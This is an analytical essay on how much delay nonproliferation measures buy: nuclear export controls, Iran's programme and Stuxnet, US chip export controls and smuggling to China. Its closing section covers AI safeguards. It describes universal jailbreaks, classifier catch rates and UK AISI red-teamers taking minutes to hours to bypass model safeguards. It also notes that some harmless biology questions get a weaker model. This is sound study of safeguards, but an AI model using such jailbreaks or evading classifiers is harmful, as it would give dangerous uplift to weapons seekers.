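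Governments that depend heavily on the United States have the most to lose from American sanctions, so the threat of sanctions deters them from seeking nuclear weapons. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb and the threat deters 15. The US then imposes sanctions on the other five, which care least about them, and only one stops. Counting only those five gives a success rate of 20%, even though the policy kept 16 of the 20 governments from getting a bomb.

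The argument convincingly explains why sanctions look so ineffective, but it doesn't show that export controls work. The Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at about the same time as the American laws. In an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book, MacDonald points out that it is hard to separate the effects of American policy from those of other changes in the same years.

Koch (2023), in *Nuclear Decisions*, studies what governments do once they have started a nuclear weapons programme. She follows nine states through three periods, beginning in 1941, 1965 and 1975, over which international constraints grew steadily tighter. She finds that leaders of even determined states repeatedly decide whether to speed up, slow down or stop, and that outside constraints change the consequences of each choice. If so, a long delay helps partly because leaders have to make that decision more times. But the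 constraints included politics, law and norms as well as supply, so comparing the periods can't show how many years export controls alone added.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

With so few cases, one different outcome can noticeably change the success rate. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and Braut-Hegghammer's mid-1990s estimate is right, four of the ten later projects would have succeeded instead of three. The average of 17 years is based on only three countries, and it leaves out projects that might have succeeded if they had lasted longer.

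Secrecy makes it hard to date the start and end of a programme. Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 war were shocked by how much it had hidden, and American analysts later wrongly concluded that Iraq had restarted its weapons programmes. The analysts also believed that North Korea had one or two bombs by the 1990s, but its first test, in 2006, largely failed. Any estimate of delay compares these uncertain dates with the date a government would have got the bomb without the controls, which nobody can observe.

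Comparing tightly restricted countries with others won't show whether supply controls delay weapon programmes. Suppliers refuse sales mainly to the governments they fear most, which are often the ones that most want a bomb and will spend the most to get one. The most restricted countries could therefore be the most likely to build a bomb, even if every refusal slowed them down.

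## Iran's nuclear programme: repeated delays and what they bought

Iran began working on gas centrifuges in the mid-1980s and, as far as outsiders know, still had no nuclear weapon in December 2026. During that time, other governments held its programme back with export controls, sanctions, sabotage, a negotiated agreement and air strikes. If repeated delays add up, the effect should be visible in Iran.

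Iran has always said that its programme is peaceful. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that it had run a secret weapons project until 2003 and then halted it, mainly because of international pressure. Until the strikes of June 2025, they continued to judge that Iran's leaders had not decided to build a bomb. For most of this period, then, the delays lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb if it ever chose to, rather than slowing an active race for one.

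### What breakout time measures

Officials usually describe that margin as breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb. It depends on how many centrifuges the state has, how good they are, and how enriched its uranium already is. Power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons need about 90%. The early stages of enrichment take most of the work, so a country with a stockpile at 60% has done nearly all the work needed to reach weapons grade.

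American officials have published or leaked estimates for Iran since before the 2015 agreement.

| Date | Estimated breakout time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, before any deal | 2 to 3 months | Obama administration |
| 2016 to 2018, under the agreement | About 12 months | Obama administration |
| February 2023 | About 12 days | Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official |
| May 2025 | Probably less than a week | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

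Breakout time covers only producing the nuclear material, and a state also has to build a working device and something to carry it. In March 2023 Mark Milley, then the top American general, thought the work beyond the material would take Iran several more months. CNN reported in June 2025 that American intelligence estimated Iran was up to three years from having a weapon it could deliver, at a time when its breakout time was under a week.

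Engineers can also do much of the other work while the centrifuges run. If the device takes a year to build, raising breakout time from three months to 12 may hardly delay the finished weapon. Governments still care about breakout time because enrichment is the easiest stage to watch and stop. It needs large plants that inspectors can visit, whereas a state can move the finished material to a hidden workshop. Inspectors would have many chances to detect and report a 12-month breakout, but a six-day one could be over between two visits.

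### Export controls and sanctions

Iran bought its first centrifuge designs and parts from A. Q. Khan's network in 1987, but it did not start enriching uranium at its main plant, near the town of Natanz, until 2007. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of that 20-year gap export controls caused. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, judged that efforts to disrupt Iran's illegal purchases had slowed the centrifuge programme significantly, but gave no figure. Part of the effect was indirect, because Iran had to rely on smugglers, and a foreign intelligence service reportedly sabotaged some of the equipment it bought abroad.

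Sanctions helped diplomacy more than they delayed the programme. In 2012, American and European measures roughly halved Iran's oil exports, which made sanctions relief a valuable offer in exchange for limits on enrichment. Iran accepted a temporary freeze on parts of its programme in November 2013.

But the pressure also led Iran to withdraw some of inspectors' access. In late 2003 Iran began letting the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, visit more places and see more records than its basic agreement required. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), this ended in February 2006, the month the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran also learned to make its own centrifuges because it couldn't buy them openly, and no later measure has taken away that skill.

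### Stuxnet

Most experts think the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked the centrifuges at Natanz. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there. Albright and colleagues estimated this number from the inspectors' quarterly reports and thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation. They couldn't be sure, because a badly made batch of centrifuges might have failed in the same way, and they found no confirmation that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was designed to attack.

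The loss came to about 12% of the 8,692 centrifuges installed at the peak. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10% of Iran's centrifuges normally broke each year, so Stuxnet may have destroyed about as many as Iran would have lost in a bad year without it. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed far below what the machines should have produced.

Obama administration officials privately estimated that the Stuxnet sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, found the evidence for any serious damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the attack was badly timed and may even have benefited Iran on balance. According to Physics Today's summary of her case, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), the attack exposed weaknesses that would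 otherwise have stayed hidden, and Iran had more centrifuges and higher enrichment levels afterwards.

Other sceptics point to the stockpile. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iran's low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best. The stockpile's growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could tell from the shape of the curve whether it had been delayed by a year. If a stockpile grows tenfold in five years at a steady percentage rate, starting a year late makes it only 37% smaller at any given date, and it still grows steeply.

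Stuxnet probably achieved little. It broke equipment but left Iran's knowledge intact, or improved it, and there is no sign that it weakened Iran's interest in enrichment. Even a two-year setback would have ended before the interim deal, which came nearly four years after the damage. The best argument for Stuxnet is that it may have helped keep Israel from bombing Iran. American officials reportedly hoped that sabotage would persuade the Israeli government to hold off, and Israel did not bomb Iran in those years.

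### The 2015 agreement

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage, gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and agreed not to enrich above 3.67%. These measures raised its breakout time from two or three months to about a year. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions.

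The agreement added nine or ten months to the time Iran would have needed to make a bomb's worth of material. Some officials claimed that Stuxnet caused a two-year delay, but a programme starts catching up immediately after sabotage. Under the agreement, Iran stayed about a year away from that point for as long as it kept to the limits, which it did until the middle of 2019. Inspectors also gained access to the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have been harder to equip.

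Under the agreement, Iran kept its scientists and their knowledge and continued some research. Critics objected that the limits were temporary and that lifting sanctions gave Iran money. Had the agreement held, some restrictions on centrifuges would have loosened by now, but the caps on the stockpile's size and enrichment level would have lasted until 2031.

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, hoping to force Iran into a stricter one. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them one at a time. In November 2020, assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's old weapons project. Within days, parliament passed a law ordering higher enrichment and fewer inspections. In April 2021, sabotage cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60% for the first time. Iran blamed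 Israel for both attacks.

In these cases, delaying measures seem to have made the problem worse, though the attacks may have changed the timing of Iran's actions more than their direction. Members of parliament had proposed the law months before the killing, and Iran wanted bargaining power for talks with the new American president. Either way, the IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it cannot say how many centrifuges the country has.

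The speed of the decline also shows how much Iran had learned. Iran took 20 years to go from its first centrifuge parts to enrichment at Natanz, but less than two to go from the agreement's limits to 60% enrichment. By June 2025 it had nearly 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium, almost 50 times the agreed limit, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* warned that month that Iran's past weapons work, as well as its enrichment, left it better placed to move quickly towards a bomb.

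### The strikes of June 2025

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Rauf (2025), in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, adds that the strikes hit a centrifuge factory and the buildings where Iran prepared uranium for enrichment.

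Official estimates of the setback varied widely. A first assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. In early July the Pentagon's spokesman estimated one to two years, "probably closer to two". Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months.

These estimates partly measure different things. A government could get a few hundred centrifuges running in a small hall long before it rebuilt three plants and the factories that supplied them. The small hall might be enough for a first bomb if the uranium enriched to 60% survived. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran may still have enough uranium for up to ten bombs if it is enriched further. If the stockpile was enough for ten, destroying nine tenths of it would still have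 left enough for one.

In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso list two key sites that neither Israel nor the United States attacked in June, one of them a complex under a mountain near Natanz. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, making the campaign one of the few measures aimed at knowledge as well as equipment. It is unclear how much expertise Iran lost, since the programme employs thousands of people.

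Inspectors lost far more access in 2025 than in 2021. On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that morning and they never went. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

Diplomats tried to use the time. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed on steps for restarting inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had already moved to restore UN sanctions over Iran's breaches of the 2015 agreement, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran responded by suspending the inspection deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, though its president promised to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran formally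 ended the deal in November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium.

### War in 2026 and what inspectors can see

American and Iranian negotiators held talks in Geneva in February 2026, with Grossi advising on inspections. On 27 February the IAEA described those negotiations as "ongoing", PBS reported. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

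The new war seems to have added little delay. After three months of it, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of the nuclear programme, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran nuclear programme* (2026). This was partly because the agency could see so little. Satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant, but they can't show the condition of underground halls.

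In June 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. It called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and for the United States to waive some sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The governments gave themselves 60 days to reach a full agreement and missed the deadline. By July American forces were striking Iran again. US intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026).

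The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement in June 2025. In September 2026 the American, British, French and German governments proposed a resolution to take the formal step that the agency's statute requires after such a finding. In their joint statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they said the board had delayed this step for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate.

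As of early December 2026, the United States and Iran have no final deal. Mediators are still at work (Higashi, *An Iran-US deal is still possible*, 2026). The United States wants one agreement covering both inspections and the uranium, while Iran wants to proceed in stages. Iran refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). Iran's nuclear chief says no inspectors are in the country and Iranian expertise will rebuild the damaged sites (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). PressTV is Iranian state television, so this is the government's stated position rather than evidence of what Iran can do.

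The only nuclear site that inspectors visited in the autumn was the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They have not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025, and they do not know how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or whether enrichment has restarted. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they also don't know exactly where the fourth plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Foreign intelligence agencies may know more, but any breakout time given for Iran now depends on guesses about both its uranium and its centrifuges.

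### Whether the delays added up

Iran's nuclear programme has gone nearly 40 years without producing a bomb, far longer than the average of about 17 years that Hymans found for the later programmes that succeeded. We shouldn't credit all of that time to efforts to delay the programme, because Iran seems to have stopped its weapons project by choice in 2003. We also can't add up the estimated delays from each measure, because some measures overlapped and Iran made up much of the time it lost to others. Measured by breakout time, Iran was closer to a bomb in May 2025 than ever before, after about two decades of sanctions and sabotage.

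The effect on Iran's intent is the hardest to judge. Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak seems to have pushed Iraq into a secret weapons programme. There is no public proof that Iran has made the same choice since June 2025, but without inspectors, the outside world might not find out for some time if it had.

A small change in intent can matter more than a long delay. Suppose a government has a 5% chance each year of deciding to build a bomb and succeeding, which gives a 40% chance within ten years. Now suppose a strike rules out a bomb for the first two of those years. The table shows the ten-year risk for different yearly chances after that.

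| Yearly chance after the two-year delay | Chance of a bomb within ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.5%, because diplomats used the time | 18% |
| 5%, unchanged | 34% |
| 6.2% | 40% |
| 10%, because the strike convinced leaders they need a bomb | 57% |

If nothing else changes, the two-year delay reduces the risk by only six percentage points, and a rise of about a quarter in the yearly chance would cancel that. The strike looks better over only four years, because the yearly chance would have to almost double before the strike did more harm than good. People who disagree about the 2025 strikes may therefore agree on how much damage the strikes did and differ only on how far ahead to look, or on how Iran's leaders will respond.

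## Export controls on advanced chips to China

The United States and its allies restricted computer sales to rivals long before AI was a concern. In 1949 they set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which limited the technology the Soviet bloc could buy for the next 45 years, according to ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Time magazine reported during the Cold War that Western experts estimated Soviet computing was three to ten years behind American, depending on the technology. Asia Times puts the Soviet lag in electronics at at least seven years by the mid-1980s.

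CoCom's controls had many leaks. A panel of the US National Academies found that the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology was massive and often worked. Penalties could also be light. In *Circumventing restrictions*, Lotysz describes a firm that faced 55 counts before it was taken to court, and whose president then paid a fine of $10,000. Soviet policy also contributed to the lag. In *Minding the Gap*, Cappiello argues that the controls changed Soviet technology policy, and that the policies of both sides together widened the gap.

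### Why chips are a point of control

Developers train leading AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and they need more chips to run the trained models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that sits beside the processor and comes mostly from two South Korean companies. Because so few companies supply the hardware, a government can restrict it, even though it can't stop people from learning how AI works.

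AI chips also go out of date quickly. A country that has learned to build a centrifuge can use the design for decades, but AI developers have to keep buying new chips. The research group Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months. Smugglers would have to double their volume at the same rate to keep bringing in the same share of the world's new chips. A stockpile equal to 10% of a year's supply today would equal about 4% of a year's supply twelve months later.

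China is unlikely to lose interest in AI while it waits for chips, so its half-life of intent in the first section's formula is very long. American officials wanted a lead, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, calling in September 2022 for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The table lists the main changes. Its sources are the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency's later rules, and a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

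| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, extended to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China |
| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce |
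| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules; the US eased this in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the more powerful H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for supplying data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and for shipping chips to five more countries |

The H200 rule reversed a policy of refusing nearly all sales of such chips to China. It capped shipments at half of what the maker had sold for use in the United States and required independent testing of the chips (Federal Register, 2026).

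But China was then slow to let the chips in. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

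The newest rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

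As of December 2026, Chinese companies still can't legally buy Nvidia's newest chips. Sales of the H200 can be licensed, but Nvidia isn't shipping it. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass a law by the end of the year that would keep the restrictions on Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months.

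### How many chips smugglers have moved

In October 2023 CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year (CNAS 2023). This was probably too low. Allen, in *Written Testimony*, told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources described large operations by early 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

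Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the most detailed estimate so far of chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s were smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Equivalence is based on calculations per second, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. At the median, smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's AI computing power.

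Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

That agreement offers limited reassurance, because both ranges are very wide and the second method relies heavily on CNAS. Two cases also account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in the first count, and many of the allegations are unproven. Most importantly, nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If all 280,000 reached China, the total smuggled would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80% of it, or 2.8 million if they had found 10%.

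Trade records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this size is consistent with large-scale smuggling.

Smuggling also seems to have grown. Epoch's median estimate tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Part of the rise came after the US restricted the H20, when buyers who had lost a legal chip had more reason to look for an illegal one. The suicide studies rarely found this kind of substitution, in which the replacement (often a Blackwell chip) was much more powerful than the restricted product.

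Export controls can still limit how many chips a buyer gets, even when smuggling succeeds. Epoch notes that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a fixed budget buys only half to two thirds as many chips.

### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

In the largest prosecution, employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, are accused of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was sending them on to China. Singapore has charged three people in a case involving $390 million of transactions.

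Enforcement has been small compared with the smuggling trade. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit in three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's annual enforcement budget was $55 million. Prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but they tend to come long after the chips have gone and rarely recover them.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as Huang's first acknowledgement that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

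The testimony confirms that smuggling happens but gives little evidence of how much. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that is the second large case in Epoch's count. McGuire writes that Huang would not or could not say. Megaspeed's sites appear to hold about 50,000 fewer Nvidia chips than it imported, but nobody has shown publicly where the rest went. Epoch allows that none of them may have reached China.

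Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. If that report is right, a chipmaker can't cut off a buyer by policing only its own sales.

### Stockpiles and rented chips

Buyers have got around the controls legally as well as by smuggling. Before the December 2024 limits on high-bandwidth memory took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, according to Epoch AI in *Will Huawei Catch Up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). That was enough for one to two million Chinese AI chips, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. For more than a year, therefore, the new limits did little to hold back chip production.

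Companies stockpiled finished chips too. TechCentral reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent billions on Nvidia chips. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between 2024, when Nvidia introduced them, and April 2025, when the US began requiring a licence to export them. These sales were legal, so they reflect where the US had set the limit rather than how well it enforced that limit.

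Renting chips abroad may be the largest way around the controls. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally use Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre legally, and the smuggling estimates don't include this use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that at most about 9 million H100-equivalents were available to rent worldwide at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies rented a tenth of that number, they had the use of 900,000, more than Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share they actually rented.

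At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The November rule covers such access, but it is too recent to have had a measurable effect. This access should be easier to stop than smuggling, because a government can cut off rented computing but can't take back a smuggled chip.

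### How much computing power China has

Epoch estimates that China has about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, including chips it made itself, and the United States has 72%. The figures in Epoch's smuggling report imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 1.2 million came from legal imports and domestic production.

These totals could be very inaccurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because little information about the country's data centres is public. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't properly enforce its controls without knowing how much computing power China has and how China uses it.

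Chinese-made chips can't yet fill the gap. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much slower, its output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's best chip has about half the processing speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

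Memory is the main bottleneck. Only about 240,000 of those 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half will use slower memory, and most of the rest will use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

Huawei compares better on other measures. Epoch's rough prices suggest that its newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar, which matters a lot for running models. Huawei also links thousands of chips into one system to make up for each chip's weakness. But its software is less mature than Nvidia's, so developers probably get less out of the chips than their specifications suggest.

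Chinese developers' choices suggest that the shortage is real. Of 22 notable models that CNAS identified as developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI companies, tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

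Chinese technology executives have given conflicting accounts of how much the controls matter. A campaign page by the Center for AI Safety, which supports the controls, reports that DeepSeek's chief executive called them the biggest barrier to Chinese AI. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* that there was "no need to worry" about American restrictions, but Huawei sells alternatives to the restricted chips and so has a commercial interest in that view. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is evidence against a severe shortage at that time.

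### Whether the controls hasten their own replacement

Supporters of the controls argue that China's shortage of computing power will matter more as AI grows. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the US should keep the restrictions. Janet Egan of CNAS told Time in 2026 that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI.

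Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Before the controls, Chinese developers had little reason to use Huawei's software because Nvidia's worked better. Many now have to use it, which helps Huawei find and fix faults. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, puts Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips at $340 million in late 2023 and $4.73 billion two years later. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), Huang said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", though Nvidia has a commercial interest in keeping it.

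The revenue figures overstate how independent Huawei has become. Its leading chip in 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea, so some of its revenue growth came from parts that got past the controls. Huawei had released the first version of its AI software in 2018, four years before the chip rules, and China might have backed its own chipmakers even without them.

The critics are probably right that the controls have helped Huawei to some degree, but in 2026 that help is almost certainly worth less to China than the chips it lost. A very generous assumption for the critics is that Huawei would have made no AI chips without the controls. Even then, China would have had more computing power without the controls if it had bought another 4% of Nvidia's output on top of what it actually obtained. In 2024, even with controls in force, Chinese customers legally received about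 a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

The controls could have a different effect in the 2030s. Futurum expects China to stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027 or 2028. Epoch expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia until at least 2030, even if Chinese memory production grows 18-fold. Both forecasts could come true, since China could make all its own AI chips and still have too few. But the US would then have lost most of its ability to restrict China's supply.

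CoCom is only a weak guide to how chip controls will affect China. The Soviet Union also tried to replace the technology it couldn't buy, and it fell further behind. But the Soviet chip industry never had customers like China's large commercial technology companies, which want to buy Chinese replacements.

### What China would have had without the controls

To measure the effect of the controls, we would need to know how much computing power China would have today without them. As a rough guide, if world capacity doubles every nine months, halving a country's computing power sets it back nine months. The table uses this reasoning to show how the estimated delay varies with the share of world computing power China would have without the controls. It takes China's actual share as 10% and assumes the controls did not change the world total.

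| China's share of world AI computing without the controls | Effect of the controls |
|---|---|
| 8%, because domestic chipmaking grew more slowly | China is about 3 months ahead |
| 10% | None |
| 15% | China is about 5 months behind |
| 20% | China is about 9 months behind |
| 30% | China is about 14 months behind |

These delays in computing power do not translate directly into delays in AI, because developers can partly make up for a shortage with better methods. The best Chinese models trail the American leaders by months. A shortage also matters less to a developer who only needs to reach a fixed level of ability than to one trying to lead the field.

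It is hard to estimate how many chips Chinese firms would have bought without export controls. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they might not have been able to afford chips on an American scale. But their revenue may be low partly because they have too few chips to serve more customers.

The H200 sales are a poor test of what happens when the US relaxes a control, because Beijing kept most of the chips out. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have added nearly a third to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. China's own policy therefore caused some of the shortage in 2026.

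Having lost access to American chips before, Beijing has good reason not to depend on them again, even if China needs them. It may also have been bargaining when it refused them in 2026. We therefore can't infer from that refusal how many chips China would have bought if the controls had never existed.

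## Safeguards on AI models: how much attacker time they cost

Export controls on chips limit who can build a powerful AI model, and a company that has built one can limit how people use it. Most leading models run on the developer's servers, so the developer can check each request, refuse to answer, and change the safeguards at any time. The main worry is that a model might help someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon or attack computer systems.

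Expert testers keep getting past the safeguards on AI models, though the best safeguards now take hours to beat instead of minutes. How much harm this delay prevents depends on whether an attacker faces it once or repeatedly.

### The layers of protection

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. The developer bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder to open a new account. The developer also pays people to report weaknesses, and retrains its models every 24 hours to address the ones it knows about.

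Companies build these layers in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a public report on that model's abilities and safety tests, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and pause an answer while a second system checks it. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a biology request to its Fable 5 model, a less capable model answers instead. This resembles the gas and pesticide cases, where people could still find a substitute, but usually a less dangerous one. It also means some biologists with harmless questions get a weaker model.

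OpenAI's monitoring caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases in a deliberately difficult test set. Misses aren't independent, because a technique that gets one dangerous request past the monitor may work every time. Someone making three dangerous cyber requests therefore has a better chance of getting all three through than the less than 1% they would have if misses were independent. For this reason, testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get a model to answer most of the requests it is meant to refuse.

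### How long expert testers need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests leading models by posing as an attacker. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those from a similar model with no safeguards.

The time experts needed to get past safeguards rose sharply in one area, biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to get answers from one leading system and more than seven hours from another released six months later, a roughly 40-fold increase. They could use a publicly known weakness against the first system but needed a new attack for the second. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

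The 40-fold figure compares only two systems in one of the best-defended areas, so it doesn't describe AI models in general. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the UK AISI team, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and expects attackers to keep improving.

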